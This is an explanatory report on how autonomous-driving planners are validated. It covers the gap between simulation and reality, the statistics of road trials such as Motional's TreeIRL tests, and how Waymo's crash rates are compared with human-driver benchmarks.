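Many simulators give the policy the exact position of every road user, but a real car has to estimate these positions from its sensors. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, measured the difference for a policy that drives from an overhead map of the road, lane markings and other road users. The simulator CARLA supplies a perfect map, but on the road their van had to build one from a single front camera. They built the camera-based map in CARLA too and compared it with the perfect one in 200 frames. The camera-based map marked 51% of the area as road, compared with 31% in the perfect map. For vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights, the two maps overlapped by less than 1%.

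Vehicles also respond differently to the same command. With the front wheels turned by an angle δ, a vehicle follows a circle of radius L/tan δ, where L is the distance between its axles. At ten degrees, a car with L = 2.7 metres turns in a radius of 15 metres, while Huang and colleagues' van, with L = 3.67 metres, needs 21 metres. Their policy therefore outputs a target curvature and speed, which a separate controller converts into steering and throttle for the particular vehicle. The controller cannot always match these targets exactly. In CARLA, adding it cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 37% with the perfect map. Switching to the camera-based map reduced the rate further to 27%.

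Computing delay is easy to overlook because a simulator can pause while the policy works out its next action. On the road, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers three metres during a 0.2-second delay. Tomov and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional tested two programs that turn a planned trajectory into a motion the car can carry out. A simple smoother took 15 milliseconds on average, while the more elaborate Lab2Car averaged 73 milliseconds and took up to 247.

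The tree-search planner braked harshly once every 9.2 miles with the smoother and once every 5.2 miles with Lab2Car. Braking was probably worse with Lab2Car because the planner requests slightly more braking at each update and assumes the car has already carried out its last request. While Lab2Car is still processing one request, the planner adds several more, so the next request Lab2Car receives is for hard braking. DriveIRL, an older planner, starts each plan from the car's measured position, and it drove more smoothly with Lab2Car. The evidence is weak because the tree-search figures come from only 7 and 12 harsh-braking events.

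The remaining source is the behaviour of other road users. In Motional's most detailed simulator, which uses log replay, other cars rear-ended the ego vehicle in 16–28% of runs.

### What researchers have measured

Research on the gap between simulation and reality focuses most on what the car's sensors detect. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 105 examined cameras, lidar or radar, 50 examined the realism of surrounding traffic, 37 examined vehicle dynamics, and only two modelled computation time.

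Most of the studies (179) tried to reduce the gap, but a reduction doesn't necessarily make test results more reliable. A more realistic camera image affects a test result only if it changes the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. To trace this effect, a study would need to measure several steps between the image and the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as crashes. Only 61 studies covered at least two of these, and three covered all four. Outsiders can rarely check the work because 188 studies released no code, data or other material.

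The review calls for new benchmarks in which the same system drives matching scenes in simulation and in reality, with every combination of pass and fail reported. An invented example with 100 scenes shows why the combinations matter:

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 8 | 82 |

The simulator missed eight of the ten real failures and raised eight false alarms. These errors cancel out in the overall failure rate, which is 10% in both settings, so comparing only the rates would make the simulator look perfectly accurate.

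### Correlation and ranking

A developer can check whether a simulator's scores correlate with scores from road tests, and whether both rank policies in the same order. The scores can differ and still pass both checks. If a simulator always shows twice as much hard braking as road tests, the developer can halve the figure, and the ranking is unaffected.

A simulator's results can correlate well with road tests across events even when it ranks two policies wrongly. For example, it may reproduce which junctions are difficult for one policy but leave out the computing delay that makes another policy brake harshly on the road. It could then wrongly rank the second policy above the first.

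The usual measure of agreement between two rankings of n policies is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Road trials usually compare very few policies, which makes agreement weak evidence. Two random rankings of two policies agree half the time, and two random rankings of four policies agree completely once in 24 times.

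### Using simulation to sharpen a road estimate

If simulated and real results correlate, a developer can get more information from a limited number of road tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with n events measured both on the road and in simulation, plus k events measured only in simulation. Their estimate of average road performance is

(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ,

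where F is a road result, G the simulated result for the same event, G′ a result from the simulation-only events, and β the weight given to the simulator.

Suppose the car stayed an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle over 100 road events. The simulated average is 9.5 metres for the same events and 9.0 metres for 1,000 others, so the road sample probably contained more open space than usual. With β = 0.9, the estimate drops to 10 − 0.9 × (9.5 − 9.0) = 9.55 metres. If the simulator added two metres to every distance, the estimate would be the same, because the error cancels out when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

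With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

[1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)] · Var(F)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between road and simulated results. Road tests alone have a variance of Var(F)/n. If ρ² is 0.57 and extra simulation is plentiful, k/(k + n) is close to 1 and 43% of the variance remains. Achieving the same precision on the road alone would take 1/0.43, or about 2.3 times as many tests. With only as many extra simulated events as road events, 72% of the variance remains, which is worth about 1.4 times as many tests.

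Luo and colleagues tested the method by running the same policy on real drives and in a simulator. The simulator reconstructs recorded scenes and can generate new camera views when the car leaves its recorded path.

| Events | Measure | Road events | Extra simulated events | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | Distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Junctions | Distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
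| Curves | Distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves | Distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

For the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, road tests alone would have needed 807 events to match the precision the method reached with 138. The last row is less certain because the variances printed in the paper imply a reduction of 92%, but the maximum under the formula is 85% with this many simulated events. The correct figure is probably 74.3%.

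The correlations were above 0.9, probably in part because the simulator reconstructed the same drives it was compared with. A policy that departs further from the recordings could have a lower correlation, so a developer would need to measure the correlation again after a major change to the policy.

The paper's other driving experiment took place entirely in simulation. It used open-loop tests in nuPlan, which take little compute, to estimate closed-loop results, and reduced the variance by up to 35%. This can save computing time, but it isn't evidence about real roads. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so the basic method reduced the variance by just 0.3%.

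Sim2Val estimates averages, so it can miss an increase in near-crashes if the car's average distance from other vehicles stays the same. It also assumes that the road and simulated events are random samples of the same driving conditions. If the developer picks unusually hard events for the road tests, the estimate no longer describes ordinary driving.

### TreeIRL in Las Vegas

Motional's TreeIRL is one of the few learned planners with published results from both large-scale simulation and public roads. It combines a search for safe trajectories with a network trained to recognise human-like ones:

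1. A prediction network estimates where nearby vehicles will go over the next eight seconds.
2. A method called Monte Carlo tree search explores how the ego vehicle could change its speed. Every half-second it can choose one of five values of jerk, which makes about 150 billion possible sequences. The search runs 400 times, favouring choices that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. The score penalises collisions, small gaps, harsh movements and departures from the speed limit.
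3. The search passes on 100 promising trajectories.
4. A scoring network picks the most human-like one. Tomov and colleagues trained it on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. In each situation, they marked the candidate closest to what the human did, leaving out any that would have hit another vehicle. Training then raised exp(z\*)/Σ exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the score of candidate i and z\* is the score of the marked one.

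The search makes collisions unlikely but does not rule them out. TreeIRL also controls only speed along the centre of the lane, so it does not initiate lane changes or steer around obstacles. The team also tried putting a learned policy inside the search, but some versions took more than half a second per plan, too slow for a car that needs ten plans a second.

Tomov and colleagues first compared seven planners on 7,051 nuPlan scenes from Las Vegas. They dropped three: IDM, an imitation-trained network called PBP, and their own version of the self-play system GIGAFLOW. PBP had at-fault collisions in 5% of scenes, compared with 1% for TreeIRL. Their GIGAFLOW version left the drivable area in 11%.

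Comparing the remaining four planners can show what each part of TreeIRL contributes. "Tree search alone" takes the search's top trajectory without using the human-trained scorer. DriveIRL has a similar scorer but chooses from a fixed set of speed changes, most of which don't suit the situation. DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter that removes trajectories likely to cause a collision. All four drove in Motional's detailed simulator, which runs the car's full software, and then on public roads in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a safety driver.

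| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: at-fault collisions in 134 difficult cut-ins | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Simulation: front collisions in 717 full-software runs | 4% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Simulation: brake taps per run | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Road: miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Road: safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
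| Road: miles per takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Road: miles per brake tap | 1.08 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Road: miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |

Over the 536 miles, TreeIRL went furthest between takeovers, about twelve times as far as DriveIRL. The paper's claim of a safety gain of about two orders of magnitude fits only takeovers in which the safety driver stepped in to avoid hitting the car ahead. DriveIRL had 25 of these in 64 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268. Four of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers involved traffic lights, and the other 11 fall outside the three categories the paper reports separately.

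The human-trained scorer seems to have made the ride smoother. The test team recorded jerky driving once every 2.8 miles with tree search alone and once every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL. TreeIRL also went 2.3 times as far between takeovers, but each system had only 15 takeovers, so the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 4.8.

The simulator predicted safety better than comfort. TreeIRL tied for the fewest front collisions in simulation and had the fewest takeovers per mile on the road, while DriveIRL was worst on both. Motional defined brake taps identically in both settings, but DriveIRL had the fewest in simulation and the most on the road. Across the four planners, the rank correlation between brake taps in simulation and on the road was −0.2.

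Tomov and colleagues think takeovers are the main reason for DriveIRL's reversal, because safety drivers often brake suddenly when they take over. DriveIRL had about 150 brake taps and 45 takeovers, so takeovers would account for the difference from TreeIRL only if each one caused about two brake taps. The simulator has no safety driver, so it could not have shown this effect.

TreeIRL was not the best on every measure of comfort, although the paper says it was. An automatic classifier found one case of mildly uncomfortable braking in DriveIRL's 64 miles, compared with 17 in TreeIRL's 268, but the people in the car recorded about 20 cases for DriveIRL.

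The claim that TreeIRL drives like a person has less support. In the nuPlan scenes, its average distance from the human driver's position was 3.75 metres, slightly more than DriveIRL's 3.53. In the detailed simulator, it also spent more time above the speed limit than the other three planners. The road trial did not compare any of the planners with a human driver.

### Other road trials of learned planners

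DriveIRL's original road test in Las Vegas was much shorter. Tomov and colleagues reported two takeovers in 8.8 miles without the safety filter and none in 6.9 miles with it. The second result is weak evidence of safety, because at the rate Motional later measured for DriveIRL-Safe, a 6.9-mile drive has a 36% chance of passing without a takeover. SafetyNet, another planner for real cars, handles unsuitable plans differently, replacing the learned trajectory with one from a set of rule-based lane-following trajectories.

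Huang and colleagues tested their driving policies on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on one day in December 2025. They had trained the policies in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, with a reward based partly on a vision-language model's assessment of the scene, and did no further training on real driving. Each policy drove an electric Ford van at up to 15 km/h, with a safety driver on board, and had 20 attempts at each task. The researchers report the number of trials but not the miles driven.

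| Successful trials out of 20 | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at a stop sign | 15 | 2 |

DriveVLM-RL, whose reward focuses more on hazards such as pedestrians, also did better in simulation, with eight successes in 30 runs (27%) compared with six in 30 (20%). That difference is too small to establish a ranking.

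DriveVLM-RL succeeded far more often on the road than in CARLA because the road tasks were easier. The simulated routes were three kilometres long, with dense traffic and traffic lights, while the van in the Madison road trial handled one hazard at a time on a simple road. The policy's success rate fell to between 0% and 10% in CARLA towns where it had not trained. The trial is therefore evidence that the policy can work with a real camera and van, but not that it can drive in unfamiliar places.

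### What a few hundred miles can show

A short road trial can measure common events quite well. TreeIRL's 268 miles produced about 111 reports of discomfort, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The 15 takeovers give a less precise estimate of one every 11 to 32 miles. A trial of this size can also reveal recurring faults, such as DriveIRL's failure to slow down for the car ahead or DriveIRL-Safe's tendency to drive too slowly, which the team recorded every 2.8 miles.

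A short road test cannot measure crash rates. A car that drives 268 miles without a crash could still have a true rate as high as one crash every 90 miles, and the safety driver's job is to prevent crashes. Showing that a car crashes less often than people do requires a fleet and millions of miles of driving.

Takeovers are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on the safety driver's judgement. When Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation, they found that many would not have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. A nervous safety driver could therefore make a planner look more dangerous than it is. To make comparisons fairer, a developer can rotate the planners among the same drivers and routes, without telling the drivers which planner is in control.

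Tomov and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose a few promising planners, then testing those on the road early in development. This saves time but leaves unknown how the rejected planners would have driven on the road. Motional rejected its version of GIGAFLOW partly for poor comfort in simulation, but its detailed simulator's comfort rankings of the remaining planners later matched the road results poorly. Including one rejected planner in the road trial, if it is safe enough to drive with supervision, would help show whether simulation is a good basis for rejecting planners.

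## Judging safety from crash records on public roads

Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis now drives a few hundred miles every minute. Its record is long enough to measure the rate of injury crashes well, but not the rate of deaths.

### How many miles a claim needs

If an event happens at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

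*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that a car does no worse than 1.09, at the bottom of that range, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would need about 435 million.

Safety can be judged much sooner from injury crashes because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 per million miles on the streets where it operates, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches that rate. A large gap between two crash rates also takes fewer miles to establish than a small one (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020).

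These calculations assume that the same driver covers all the miles. When a company changes its software, the earlier miles become evidence about a slightly different driver. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that most of them are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, so the fleet was adding at least 15 million miles a month.

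In one such month, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, about 10. A month is long enough to notice a release that crashes as often as people do. But a rise from 10 to 14 could easily be due to chance, and even at the human rate there would be only about 0.16 deaths in a month.

### Waymo's results

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rates below are per million miles through June 2026, and the last column gives the approximate numbers of crashes these rates imply.

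| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes, against number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 182, against 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80, against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3, against 58 |

The reduction in that row is based on only about three serious crashes, so the true figure could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so late reports could add to that count. It does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles.

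### How the human benchmark works

Waymo knows about almost every crash its cars have. The human figure is harder to establish, as Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out, because people don't report every crash. Waymo builds its benchmark in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
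2. Count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes.
3. Give each part of a city a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles.
4. Raise the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

Waymo's researchers used the same approach in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

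The second step ensures that crashes are counted the same way for the fleet and for human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's own records give the per-driver rate. Comparing that with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as a group of people who drive identically.

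The third step can change the benchmark a lot. Suppose a city centre has 8 injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. If people drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 3.2. If Waymo drives three fifths of its miles there, its benchmark becomes 5.6.

For the fourth step, Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It therefore divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises the rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without the correction, so the result doesn't depend on correcting for under-reporting. But the 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

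### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection to Waymo's safety figures is that the company produced them itself. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

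The method was independent, but the crash data came from reports that Waymo filed with the government. Companies write the descriptions in these reports, and the wording can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed events.

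In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction in any city, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different periods and outcomes. But IIHS's result is a reason to treat the 90% with some caution, as is Waymo's human benchmark for injuries in San Francisco, which is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. The gap is wider in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. But the IIHS figure for Austin is very weak evidence because it is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

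Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of those with human drivers. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

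Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures are good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, but they don't show how much smaller the 82% reduction in injuries would be if every car carried someone.

Critics also ask whether "all human drivers" is too easy a standard, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer safety equipment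 explains little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with an attentive driver still requires simulation with a reference driver.

Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi, but Waymo says public data on their crashes and mileage are too limited. NewsRadio WFLA's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) describes a study by Hunter College and the group Open Plans that rated Waymo's cars as more dangerous than New York's cabs. The report links the rating to Waymo's low mileage there, so the result is weak evidence against the much larger studies.

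The crash records also cover a limited range of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark covers the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't adjust for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the cars would do on a rural road in winter.

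### What the figures can say about imitation

Waymo's researchers have published several imitation-trained planners, but the company's crash figures measure the safety of its whole service, including the sensors, the maps, the checks before each software release and the remote staff who advise cars in uncertain situations. Waymo's safety data don't isolate the effect of imitation or show how much of the deployed driving policy came from human demonstrations. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore strong evidence for the service's safety, but only indirect evidence for any training method.

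Crash records from Tesla and the British company Wayve would be more informative, because both companies describe their systems as mainly learned end to end. But IIHS could use mileage data only from Waymo, because no other company had published enough, so its study has no comparable result for Tesla or Wayve.

Tesla's consumer system, Full Self-Driving, also needs a person ready to take over, so its crash record reflects the driver as well as the software. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) quotes the director of a car-testing firm who expects the system to make a mistake eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car would then crash once per million miles, well below the national average of about 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, even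 though the software would crash once every 1,000 miles without the driver.

A good record can also make the driver less careful. Carscoops says people begin to assume that the system can handle anything, so they may catch a smaller share of its mistakes as these become rarer.

Road tests can reveal particular faults even without a crash rate. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports on tests of a Tesla by the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, the car averaged 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times.

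The car may often have driven like that because it misidentified the speed limit, not because it imitated the many people who do the same. It displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones. The testers also found it fairly courteous to pedestrians and cyclists in other respects. The tests don't show how often any of this leads to a crash.

### What an average crash rate can hide

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The law forbids this because a child may step into the road, but it adds to the injury rate only if the car hits someone.

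Roadworks caused a similar problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. Separately, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 closure involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was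 the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

None of this could have changed the 82% figure, since the cars hit nobody and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven too few miles to compare. A regulator who looked only at the crash rate would have had no reason to act until a car hit a road worker.

Three cars made the same mistake at the closure because they run the same software, a risk that human drivers don't pose in the same way. Waymo's margins of error treat crashes as independent, but a fault shared by the whole fleet can do no harm for months and then cause several crashes in a short time, for example when a city starts a large road project.

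It is unclear whether more assertive, human-like driving played a part. Trying to get around a line of slow vehicles resembles what an impatient driver would do, but a failure to understand an unusual scene would explain both freeway incidents at least as well. In Paoletto's account, neither the department nor Waymo blames the car's driving style. To settle the question, investigators would need the car's records, which could show whether it recognised the patrol vehicles as a rolling roadblock and tried to pass them anyway.

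### How other drivers respond

An automated car can also affect safety by changing how the people around it drive. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a supervised online experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style felt more anxious when dealing with an automated car than with a human-driven one, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards it. These results come from questionnaires, and people may act differently when a mistake could hurt them.

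Crash records offer a rough check on whether people often misjudge Waymo's cars or take more risks around them. If so, drivers should rear-end Waymo's cars more often than human-driven ones. Smart Cities Dive reports that IIHS found Waymo's cars were 40% less likely than human-driven cars to be rear-ended and 91% less likely to rear-end someone else.

Among the common types of injury crash, Waymo has still improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. Its rate of these is 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for crashes between vehicles at junctions, and they now make up almost half of its injury crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Braking in a way that the driver behind expects might prevent some of these crashes, so more human-like driving could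 make the car safer here.

Jang also found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. They may have stopped in time to soften the impact, or stopped where nobody expected them to, but the records don't show which. Waymo's comparison also excludes any crash in which nothing touched its own car, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else.
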